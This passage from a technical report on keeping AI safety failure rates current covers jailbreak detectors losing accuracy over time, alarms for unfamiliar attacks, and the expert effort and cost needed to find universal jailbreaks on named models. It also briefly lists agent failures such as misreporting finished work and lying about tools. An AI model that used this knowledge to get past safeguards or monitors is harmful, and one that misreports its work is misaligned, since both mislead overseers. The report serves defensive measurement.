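At a stable point, retraining on the data the model has produced gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how far the data can move per unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

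A small example shows both outcomes. Attackers use methods A and B, and the developer divides its blocking effort between them according to their latest measured shares. When method B gets a share x of the effort, attackers use it for a share 0.5 − k(x − 0.5) of their attacks, where k is how strongly they react. For this simple estimate, the condition ε < γ/β reduces to k < 1. The stable point is a 50% share for each method. Suppose the developer starts by putting 90% of its effort into blocking method B.

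| Measurement | Method B's share if k = 0.5 | Method B's share if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 10% |
| Second | 60% | 90% |
| Third | 45% | 10% |
| Fourth | 52.5% | 90% |

Old estimates soon become good forecasts with the weaker reaction, because the distance from 50% halves each time. With the stronger one, every measurement is accurate when the developer makes it but off by 80 percentage points by the time of the next one. Measuring more often won't help if attackers respond just as quickly.

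Changing the defence more gradually can help. When k = 1, a developer who moved only halfway from 90% towards the measured 10% would land on 50% and stay there. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows much more generally that any online algorithm converges to performative stability if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which means that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

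Sudden reactions are harder to deal with. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the data flip completely when the model crosses a threshold. No stable point exists, so retraining alternates between two answers forever. Attack traffic might behave like this if someone published a tool that made switching equally easy for all attackers, because they would then all switch at the same point. If the difficulty of switching varies widely among attackers, they switch a few at a time and the response is smoother.

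In the simplest case, the defence doesn't change. The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so once attackers have finished responding, new estimates should differ only because of sampling error and ordinary drift. But attackers learn from each other, and a defence that hasn't changed for a year may face quite different attacks by the end of it.

A stable point can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points converge to the model that performs worst on the data its own deployment produces. Similarly, a safety rate that has held steady for months could mean that the developer and the attackers have both stopped adapting while the failure rate is still high.

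### The argument that few attackers adapt

Even so, all of this may hardly matter for the average. Attackers are a tiny part of traffic, and many of them don't persist. In about half of the cases that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again. Malicious users are often unoriginal, too. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the ones it caught tended to "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) offers an economic explanation for a related fact, that most internet users come to no harm in a given year. Someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average, and a trick that occasionally opens a bank account can cost far more to try on a million people than it earns.

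The ChatGPT forecasts discussed earlier also give this view some support, since the largest errors came mostly from the replay and not from the age of the conversations. But Williams and colleagues weren't testing a new safeguard against a popular jailbreak.

How much the average moves depends largely on what share of failures come from attacks. Suppose that ordinary use adds 300 failures per 100,000 requests, close to the total for disallowed content under GPT-5.4. The forecast in the two-method example is then 302 and the outcome about 313, an error of 4%. If ordinary use adds just 4 failures, as for the invented assistant in the first section, the forecast is 6 and the outcome about 17, which makes the forecast too low by a factor of 2.9. The objection is therefore right about the average in the first case, even though the forecast for attacks alone is too low by a factor of 6.6.

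The forecast for attacks is accurate only if very few attackers adapt. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in replay and 30% of the time after attackers switch methods, four switches in every hundred attacks make the actual success rate more than 1.5 times the forecast. The better a safeguard looks in replay, the lower the forecast, so fewer switches produce the same relative error. Attackers don't each have to invent a new method, since one person can find it and share it with the rest.

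An average is therefore a reasonable summary for problems like rude replies, where most failures come from ordinary requests and no single failure does much damage. It can also work for bulk fraud if the remaining ways round the defence cost more than they earn, though a developer would have to recheck this whenever a cheaper method appeared.

An average is the wrong measure for help with weapons or a serious cyberattack, because one success may be enough. An attacker with a single goal doesn't need to make a profit across a million targets, and some attackers can put in a great deal of effort. The Chinese influence operations in OpenAI's 2026 report appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that sophisticated and persistent actors continuously test its safeguards, although it warns that the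 cases it describes aren't typical misuse. A rate of one such success in ten million replies would round to zero beside the other published rates, but a service that sends 100 million replies a week would produce ten of them in that time.

For these harms, it is more useful to know how much effort a determined attacker needs. The jailbreak test in the GPT-5.6 system card uses simulated attackers who probe, adapt and escalate during a conversation, and OpenAI reports the worst-case result at different attacker budgets. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. These results have no traffic weights, so they can't go into the weighted sum, but they don't depend on attackers sending the same things they sent last month.

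## Measuring how fast attacks change

Logs of dated attacks can show how quickly a past defence went out of date, but not how attackers will respond to a new one. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on later months. Its accuracy fell slowly, and regular retraining prevented almost all of the loss. Attackers targeting a particular defence can move much faster, so a developer also needs to know how much effort a new attack takes and how long repairs take.

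### How a detector lost accuracy over nine months

Companies keep their chat logs private, so the team had to reconstruct part of the timeline. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a public site where people posted reusable jailbreaks and voted on them. The team used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate each jailbreak's votes on each day, then sampled ten jailbreaks per day. About half the samples favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, which a newcomer would probably find first. The rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might be following. About 900 more jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the harmless requests came from WildChat.

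The detector was a small language model fine-tuned to separate jailbreaks from harmless requests. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

If this detector were the only safeguard and the attacks it missed succeeded at a constant rate, the same number of attempts would produce about 27 times as many successes, and re-weighting would not show the increase.

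The detector's miss rate may have risen faster early in the test period than later. It missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while a steady rise from 0.2% to 5.5% would average a little under 3%. But the 4.2% has a margin of error of two percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

### What retraining fixed and what it missed

Piet and colleagues compared three policies at the same 0.1% false-alarm rate.

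| Policy | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| Train once, on the first month | 95.8% |
| Retrain weekly, with correct labels for every request | 99.7% |
| Retrain weekly on the detector's own labels | 99.7% |

Under the last policy, the current detector labels each week's requests, and the next detector trains on those labels as if they were correct. This worked because most new jailbreaks looked enough like old ones for the previous week's detector to recognise them.

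Monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining, with both catching 99.7% of attacks in the last month of data. That result depended on starting with a full month of human labels. With only one week of labels, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so the team compared retraining intervals at 0.3%.

| Retraining interval, starting from one week of labels | Detector's own labels | Correct labels |
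|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Monthly | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |

With correct labels, the retraining interval hardly mattered. The self-trained detector did worse because it was training on its own labeling mistakes, and longer intervals gave it more of them. A developer with a limited budget should pay for a good first month of labels before more frequent retraining. These intervals are for training a detector. Measuring a failure rate also requires enough failures to count, which the window formula takes into account.

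Self-labelling may work less well in real traffic. About one in six requests in this dataset is a jailbreak. If only one in 1,000 were, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about as many false alarms as real detections, so about half of the "attacks" in the next training set would be harmless requests.

The retrained detector also did poorly on unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that aren't in the dataset. Among the attacks that drew a harmful answer, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. They also built a monitor that tests whether a prompt makes a model answer other harmful questions, regardless of how the prompt looks. This monitor caught 51% of the first kind and 79% of the second. On the main dataset, its accuracy didn't decline over time, but it caught fewer jailbreaks than the retrained detector and raised more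 false alarms.

The slow drift in the main results partly reflects how the team chose the data. About 3,000 of the 3,900 examples come from 76 jailbreaks on the voting site. Each jailbreak enters the data only on the day its votes peaked, so the dataset leaves out the period when only a few people knew of it. People wrote nearly all the attacks by hand, for models that are now three years old. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or weren't trying to evade it.

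The study therefore measures how known methods spread among people who copy them. It doesn't establish an upper limit on how fast someone could adapt on purpose, and neither do threat reports from AI companies. For example, the banned influence operation in the last section came back, but one case can't show how often or how soon banned groups return.

### Finding attacks that match no known family

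A rise in unfamiliar attacks is a warning that a detector's training data, and any failure rate that depends on the detector, may be out of date. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, designed an alarm for this. It works on a stream of attack prompts:

1. For each new prompt, measure how far the model's internal representation of it lies from the typical member of each known family of attacks.
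2. Turn each distance into a p-value, which is roughly the share of known examples from that family that lie at least as far out.
3. Average the evidence against each family over the last ten prompts, and keep the figure for the family that fits best.
4. Raise the alarm if even that family fits badly three times in a row.

Using the best-fitting family avoids most false alarms when attackers switch from one known method to another. Qian and colleagues tested the alarm on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, hiding one of 11 attack methods at a time. The alarm detected 46% of switches to the hidden method, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither version raised an alarm in any of the 1,835 streams that contained a single known method.

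In a separate test, adding either version to an existing filter blocked 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that would have succeeded. The best combination blocked about half of them. The extra protection required a lot of review, since only 5 to 8 of every 100 additional prompts sent for review were attacks that would have succeeded.

New methods that resemble old ones are the hardest to detect. Across the 11 methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance to the nearest known family. The test streams were simpler than live traffic because they contained only attacks and used one method at a time.

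A developer can use the same p-values to track a simpler figure, the share of confirmed attacks that match no known family. Suppose the developer sets the cut-off so that 1% of attacks from known families look unfamiliar. Among 500 confirmed attacks, about five would look unfamiliar by chance. If 30 do, around 25 of them, or 5% of the sample, are probably new. The true share may be higher, since some new attacks will look familiar. The sample should come from graded responses, because a detector that recognises only familiar attacks would miss new ones.

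### How much effort a first success takes

A developer can learn what a capable attacker could do next by paying experts to attack the system and recording how long they need. The experts usually try to find a universal jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the clearest example of safeguards improving. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But between two leading systems released six months apart, the expert time needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Experts could use a publicly known weakness against the earlier system but needed a new jailbreak for the later one.

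Safeguards can be much weaker outside the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reports that a jailbreak takes about five hours of effort for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers should therefore record effort separately for each group of harmful requests.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model can fall as well as rise, so any measurement of it needs a date. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that more than 1,700 hours of expert testing had produced no universal jailbreak. In February, the AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of attack. In April, its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The systems and testers differed, so these figures don't measure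 how much easier attacks became.

Cost is easier to compare across models than expert time, because a program can run the same attacks on all of them. The non-profit FAR.AI did this in July 2026 for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It combined 67 mostly public techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject area, such as chemical weapons. The table's $14,000 lower bound comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

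| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. Random search also makes weak models look safer than they are. For Grok, the share of attacks that were universal rose from 6% to 77% when an expert chose the combinations. Finding no universal attacks among 1,000 random ones is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 1,000.

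More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers. OpenAI reports that testers at the AI Security Institute, who could adapt their attacks, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. For Claude Fable 5, CNAS says the institute's testers needed hours to find a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the testers could watch the GPT-5.6 safeguards' decisions in real time, which real attackers can't do, and OpenAI worked before launch to fix the jailbreaks they reported. Still, the results fit the previous section's finding that defences which hold against fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones.

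Estimates of how much effort an attack takes can depend heavily on what counts as success. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early version of its classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight harmful questions, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes plotting a curve for each tester that shows harmful requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer then adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans and estimates how many attackers would be willing to spend that long.

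Small teams of testers also give noisy results. If the standard deviation of the time to a first success equals its mean, as it does for waits between random events, an average from four testers has a standard error of about half the average. A fall from seven hours to five would then be weak evidence of a real change, but a fall to 40 minutes would deserve attention.

### The age of the attacks in a test set

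A defence can score well simply because the test attacks are old. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well than new versions, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. So they wrote new prompts that used the same methods. Developers should also check the age of the methods by recording when each test attack's wording first appeared and when its method did, since a test set of prompts from last month may still contain only methods from 2023.

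It also helps to score attacks separately by whether they appeared before or after the defence's last update. Anthropic did something similar in a 2025 report on its safeguards, splitting about 16,000 prompts from earlier expert testing in half by date. Training a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. The classifier hadn't trained on the later half, so it had learned more than the exact attacks in its training data. But both halves came from the same testing programme, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than future attacks will.

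### How long repairs take

A new jailbreak does more damage the longer it keeps working. Anthropic said in the same report that it could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. It expected simple repairs to take 1 to 10 days in many cases and deeper ones to take weeks to months. The quick repair also increased false positives in one test, where the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of advanced science questions, up from 17.9%.

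Those times are the developer's own estimates of what it can do, and independent figures are hard to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that policymakers and the public can't see how quickly companies respond, partly because the reward programmes for reporting jailbreaks require secrecy. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the developer of Grok and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want repair times published for every model. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours and brings rising risk under control within a month.

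Repair time matters because it determines how often a developer can afford a new jailbreak. If jailbreaks don't overlap, then

share of days exposed = new jailbreaks per day × days each stays open

Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each repair takes five days, that holds only if such jailbreaks appear no more than once every 25 to 50 days. If each repair takes ten days, the limit is once every 50 to 100 days.

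Repair time should be measured from when attackers first use the jailbreak, which may be well before anyone reports it, to when the repair also blocks variations on the original attack. Once the developer knows what to look for, it can search old logs for the earliest example. The calculation should also include jailbreaks that haven't been fixed yet, since a median that covers only finished repairs will be too short.

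Each entry should also record severity, because a quick fix for a trivial jailbreak doesn't make up for a slow fix for a dangerous one. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the severity of a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic described it as potentially narrow and didn't fix it immediately. The Commerce Department responded with export controls, which led the company to withdraw the model for a time. CNAS recommends judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it keeps working through long tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can use it.

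### Testing that continues after release

An estimate of attack effort made before launch will go out of date, so attack testing has to continue. After its 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search, OpenAI says it will keep running automated attacks on the GPT-5.6 models for as long as they are in use. Outside testers are also continuing their work, and a response team reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and retests.

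The best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks before repairs and on none afterward. This is good evidence that the repairs worked against that jailbreak, but it can't show how long the next one will take to find. The AI Security Institute expected further testing to find jailbreaks similar to those it had already reported.

A developer can learn more from a continuous search by recording how much computing each new successful attack takes. If the amount rises over several months while the search methods stay the same, the defence is probably getting stronger. A sudden fall may mean the developer has introduced a weakness.

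These figures belong beside the weighted rate because they can worsen before it does. The invented record below shows how that might look.

| Measure | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-weighted rate, per 100,000 responses | 9 | 9 |
| Average expert time to a first universal jailbreak | 7 hours | 40 minutes |
| Median age of the methods in the attack test set | 8 months | 9 months |
| Confirmed attacks that match no known family | 1% | 6% |
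| Median time from discovery to repair | 4 days | 9 days |

Experts are getting through about ten times faster, more attacks are unfamiliar, and repairs are taking longer. The weighted rate shows no change, perhaps because few attackers have found the new method yet. The developer should measure the harmful-intent failure rate again now, before the next scheduled refresh, and add the unfamiliar attacks to the test set.

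## Deciding what a fixed test mix can still be used for

A fixed test mix can't track changing traffic by itself because its weights stay the same after it is assembled. It measures how often a model would fail if people still asked for the same things in the same proportions. As long as the failure rate within each group hasn't changed, simple arithmetic gives a limit on how far that figure can be from the current rate.

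### How far an old mix can be from current traffic

Let v(k) be group k's share of the fixed test mix and w(k) its share of current traffic. If each group fails at the same rate r(k) in both, the error from using the old mix is

Σ w(k) × r(k) − Σ v(k) × r(k) = Σ [w(k) − v(k)] × r(k)

The gains in share and the losses each add up to D, the total variation distance between the two mixes, so the error is

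D × (average failure rate of the share gained − average failure rate of the share lost)

where each group counts in proportion to how much it gained or lost. Neither average can be above the highest group rate or below the lowest, so

|error| ≤ D × (highest group rate − lowest group rate)

In the three-group example from the first section, the rates range from 2 to 5,000 per 100,000. If 0.2% of traffic changes group, the error is at most 0.002 × 4,998, or about 10 per 100,000. The error reaches that limit when all of the 0.2% moves from everyday to harmful-intent requests, as it did when the total rose from 9 to 19.

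With larger shifts, the limit soon becomes too loose to be useful. Bing Copilot's mix moved by at least 16.8% in six months of 2024, and with these failure rates, a shift that size could produce an error of up to 840 per 100,000. The limit is much tighter when the groups fail at similar rates. If different kinds of everyday request had failure rates between 1 and 3 per 100,000, the same shift among them would change their average by at most about 0.3 per 100,000. A developer can therefore leave the everyday part of a test set unchanged for a long time and focus on renewing the risky part.

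The error is zero if the mix hasn't changed, if every group fails equally often, or if the share gained and the share lost have the same average failure rate. The last case happens by luck, as it would in the example if sensitive requests fell from 1.0% to about 0.5% while harmful-intent requests rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The limit doesn't hold if the group failure rates change. If a new jailbreak doubles the harmful-intent failure rate, the total rises from 9 to 14 while D stays at zero. Rerunning the old prompts would miss this, because none of them contains the new jailbreak.

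It also doesn't hold if people start sending a kind of request that the test set doesn't include, because nobody knows how often the model fails on it. If such requests make up 0.1% of traffic, they could add between 0 and 100 failures per 100,000 requests, so a total of 9 on the test set could be as high as 109 in real use.

### Replaying chats from 2023 and 2024

The best test of an old mix is the WildChat replay. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT traffic from November 2025 to March 2026. The mean error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for replays of recent ChatGPT traffic.

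Both kinds of replay differ from the live product in ways that cause their own errors, so the old chats account for only part of the 2.44×. Dividing one mean by the other suggests, very roughly, that using old chats made the errors 1.4 times as large. Age isn't the only cause of that increase, because WildChat was never a random sample of ChatGPT traffic.

The old chats were less useful for predicting which of two models would fail less often in production. Those predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors are probably due to chance. If two models' true failure rates are 5 and 7.5 per 100,000 replies, separate samples of 100,000 replies would put them in the wrong order about one time in five.

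Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar analysis on more models and a slightly different list of failures, which included help with biological weapons but left out sexual content involving minors. Their figures aren't interchangeable with those in the paper.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Failure categories | 20 | 19 |
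| Error across all categories | Mean of 2.44× | 95% of predictions within about 11× |
| Mean error for misaligned behaviour | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| The same, with the model's reasoning hidden from the grader | 3.1× | 4.0× |
| Comparing models | Right about 63.9% of pairs | Mean rank correlation of 0.57 (1 is the same order) |

The row with hidden reasoning matters to outside auditors, who usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it increased the average error only somewhat, but Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

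### Why old chats predict some failures better than others

Sheahan and Carroll identified six kinds of failure as most relevant to agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools: misreporting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories.

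The 37× figure must use a different measure from the 3.6× in the table. Six of the eight misaligned behaviours are on the list, so a 37-fold gap would raise even the geometric mean for all eight to at least 15×. A few categories with almost no failures in one of the samples may have produced enormous ratios. The 37× is good evidence that old chats are a poor guide to agent failures, but it is not suitable as a correction factor.

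Ordinary failures depend mostly on what the user writes. Someone who wanted a hateful joke in 2023 probably asked for it much as someone would today, and the replay sends those old requests to the new model. If such requests have since doubled or halved as a share of traffic, the forecast will be off by a factor of two, which is about the typical error in these studies.

The old chats rarely include the kind of work in which agent failures can occur, such as a long task whose results a model could misreport. About 67% of the chats in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Agent work therefore has almost no test prompts.

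Calculator hacking under GPT-5.1 was an exception. The replay produced it about as often as real use did, although no model did it when people wrote the chats. Presumably, it requires only a user who asks for arithmetic and a model with a web browser. A replay's usefulness for measuring a new failure depends on whether the old requests can trigger it.

The production rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agent conversations than Codex. Using old chats to forecast rates for a coding agent could be even less accurate.

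### Who wrote the WildChat conversations

A fixed test mix can also be unrepresentative from the start. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers, in return for sharing their chats. Hicke and Tomlinson found that these users most resembled the heaviest users of Bing Copilot. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, 14.5% of WildChat conversations were about programming and 21.6% about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% on Copilot. Travel made up 0.6% of these light users' conversations on WildChat and 3.2% on Copilot.

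Another problem is that templated prompts make up 39% of the larger release, WildChat-4.8M. Hicke and Tomlinson found 774 templates, defining a template as a 500-character opening shared by at least 100 conversations. Many are for bulk jobs such as translating recipes or summarising job advertisements.

Copies like these can distort a safety rate. If a model failed 1% of the time on the most common template, which makes up 6.3% of the release, that template alone would add 63 failures per 100,000. A fixed test mix built from this release should include only a few copies of each template. The problem is probably smaller in OpenAI's replays, which used an earlier release that ends in May 2024, before the largest spikes in templated prompts.

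### Comparing models on the same requests

A fixed test mix is the right tool for comparing models because it holds the requests constant. If two models answer the same prompts under the same conditions and the same grader marks the answers, any difference in their failure rates comes from the models or from chance.

Testing both models on the same prompts also reduces the role of chance in the comparison. Suppose one model fails on 60 of 100,000 prompts and another on 40. With separate samples, the difference of 20 has a standard error of √(60 + 40), or 10, so it is two standard errors from zero. With the same prompts, the failures that both models share cancel out. If both fail on 35 prompts, the first model alone fails on 25 and the second alone on 5. The standard error falls to √(25 + 5), or about 5.5, which puts the same difference 3.7 standard errors from zero.

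Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat in this way to rank 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging each model's replies to 10,000 prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that writes artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, in which case the agreement would be little evidence about rare and serious failures. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but this doesn't rule out such a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

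The 63.9% accuracy came from a harder test, which compared closely related models and treated their production rates as the correct answer. Those rates also reflect changes in traffic.

A ranking that is correct on a fixed test mix can be wrong for current traffic. In this invented example, Model X is the assistant from the first section, and rates are per 100,000.

| | Everyday | Sensitive | Harmful-intent | Total, old mix | Total, harmful-intent share at 0.3% |
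|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2 | 200 | 5,000 | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| Model Y | 4 | 200 | 3,500 | 9.5 | 16.4 |

Model X does better on the old mix, and Model Y does better on the new one. A ranking holds for every possible mix only if the higher-ranked model does at least as well as the other in every group.

A fixed test mix can also show when the product has changed. If a developer runs the same prompts on the live system every week, any change in the results too large to be chance must come from the model, the system prompt, the filters or the grader. These runs would have helped to separate the effects of system-prompt updates from those of changing traffic in the weekly ChatGPT rates discussed earlier.

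Comparisons over time also require consistent grading. After OpenAI's graders changed, Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's scores on hard prompts to make them comparable with later models' scores. Training on the test prompts is harder to correct for. WildChat is public, and Hicke and Tomlinson note that researchers have already used it to fine-tune models. A model trained on these chats may do better on them than on new requests of the same kind.

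### Publishing a failure rate for each group

In all of these uses, the total on a fixed test mix is still not a current failure rate. A developer needs current weights to calculate that. The simplest way to let others use their own weights is to publish the failure rate of every request group. Suppose a health company builds a service on the example assistant, and 10% of its requests are sensitive but only 0.01% are harmful-intent. Using its own weights, the company would expect about 22 failures per 100,000 requests instead of 9.

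Nobody can reweight the ChatGPT rates that Williams and colleagues published, because those rates are broken down by kind of failure, not kind of request. GPT-5.4's rate of 110.2 sexual content failures per 100,000 replies combines how often people sent risky requests with how often the model failed on them. Applying new weights requires the two figures separately.

Readers also need to sort their own traffic into the same groups, so the developer should publish the group definitions and, if possible, the classifier. The result will still be wrong if the company's users make different requests within a group than those in the test set. For example, patients' sensitive questions may be harder or easier for the model.

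### Reporting a range of totals

A reader who doesn't know the current weights can still use a range. The developer states how far each group's share might plausibly move and reports the lowest and highest totals those shares allow.

In the three-group example, suppose sensitive requests could make up 0.5% to 2% of traffic and harmful-intent requests 0.05% to 0.3%, with everyday requests as the rest.

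| Request group | Contribution to the lowest total | Contribution to the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sensitive | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Harmful-intent | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| Total per 100,000 | 5.5 | 21.0 |

The developer would report a rate of 9 per 100,000, with a range of 5.5 to 21 for these mixes. With more groups, the developer can find the highest overall rate by giving every group its lowest allowed share, then assigning the remaining traffic to the groups with the highest failure rates first, filling each one up to its limit. Starting with the lowest failure rates instead gives the lowest overall rate.

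This range is much narrower than the general limit because it accounts for which groups can grow and by how much. The mix with the highest total differs from the original by 1.2% of traffic, and for a difference of that size the general limit allows an error of up to 60 per 100,000.

It also shows that a more precise count of harmful-intent requests would narrow the range of totals the most, because their share accounts for about 12.5 of the 15.5 points between the lowest and highest totals.

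The highest and lowest monthly shares from the past year are a reasonable starting point for the limits, which should be wider if a launch is coming. The failure rates need limits too, especially where attackers respond to defences. If the failure rate on harmful-intent requests could double, the top of the range rises from 21 to 36. Allowing for a new kind of request with a 0.01% share and an unknown failure rate would raise it by up to another 10.

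### Linking an old mix to a new one

Someone following several models over time needs a series that continues when the test mix changes. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem. A consumer price index (CPI) weights each product's price change by its share of household spending, and those shares change as people buy different things.

For the first 50 years of the US index, the Bureau of Labor Statistics replaced the weights about every 10 to 15 years. It began replacing them every two years in 2002 and now does so every year. The switch to annual replacement in January 2023 cut the average lag between a purchase and its use in the index from 36 months to 24, according to the bureau's *2023 CPI Weight Information*. The next new weights are due in February 2027, according to the bureau's *2027 CPI Weight Information*.

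At each changeover, the statisticians scale the new series to start where the old one ended, so that the change of weights doesn't itself count as inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index*, a chapter of its methods handbook, uses the term "pivot month" for the month where the two series meet, usually December.

A developer can link two test mixes in the same way:

1. Run the old and new mixes on the same model, with the same system prompt, filters and grader.
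2. Divide the old mix's failure rate by the new mix's rate to get a linking factor.
3. Multiply later results on the new mix by that factor.

Suppose a model fails 9 times per 100,000 on the old mix and 12 times on the new one, so the linking factor is 0.75. The next model fails 6 times per 100,000 on the new mix, which becomes 4.5 in the linked series. Failures fell by half on the new mix, from 12 to 6, but comparing 9 with 6 would suggest they fell by only a third. The developer should publish both 6 and 4.5, because 6 is the estimate for current traffic and 4.5 is only for comparison with the older model.

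Linking is easier for test prompts than for prices, because a developer can send an old prompt to any new model, while a shop may stop selling a product. New items are harder to link. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* suggests that a statistical office with no past prices for brisket can use the price trend of stew beef. Using the failure rate of a similar request group is riskier, since a small change in a request can turn a safe answer into a dangerous one. The developer should write test prompts for the new group instead.

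Yearly updates would be too slow for most chatbots. US prices rose by 0.37% in January 2026 with the new weights, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated that they would have risen by 0.40% with the old ones. The difference is small because price changes that month varied by only about five percentage points among the categories the Bureau lists, from about −3% for used cars to 2% for clothing. By the limit from the start of this section, a move of 1% of spending between those categories could have caused an error of at most 0.05 points. Failure rates in the three-group example differ by a factor of 2,500, so a much smaller shift can more than double the total failure rate.

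Updating weights more often carries a risk that statisticians call chain drift. Suppose the developer replaces Model X from the comparison above with Model Y, switches to the new mix, and then goes back to X. The change to Y raises the failure rate by 5% on the old mix, and the change back to X raises it by 15% on the new one. The linked series ends 21% higher than it started, although the model is the same. The Bureau of Labor Statistics checked for chain drift before adopting yearly weights and found none, but its weights and prices seldom swing back and forth this sharply.

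A developer can check for drift by keeping the original mix and running it on the newest model once or twice a year. In this case, Model X would score 9.0 on the original mix, as it did at the start, which would show that the 21% rise came from the linking.

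## Reporting an estimate so that readers can tell when it has expired

Someone reading a safety rate months after publication needs to know when the developer collected the traffic, what the sample left out and which later changes make the number unusable. OpenAI's system cards from 2026 show how much of this information one developer has reported, and how a change of method can stop readers from comparing its figures with each other.

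### OpenAI's system cards from March to November 2026

In March, OpenAI introduced its traffic-based forecasts as a pilot in the GPT-5.4 card. It used them mainly to look for large regressions, and said it would have investigated further if the most safety-relevant categories had become substantially worse. It warned that the results "reflect a particular point in time", because both the traffic and its evaluation pipeline drift. OpenAI repeated the warning in April's GPT-5.5 card, where it also called the pipeline experimental and said its estimates sometimes had significant biases. It did not say in either card how quickly the forecasts would go out of date.

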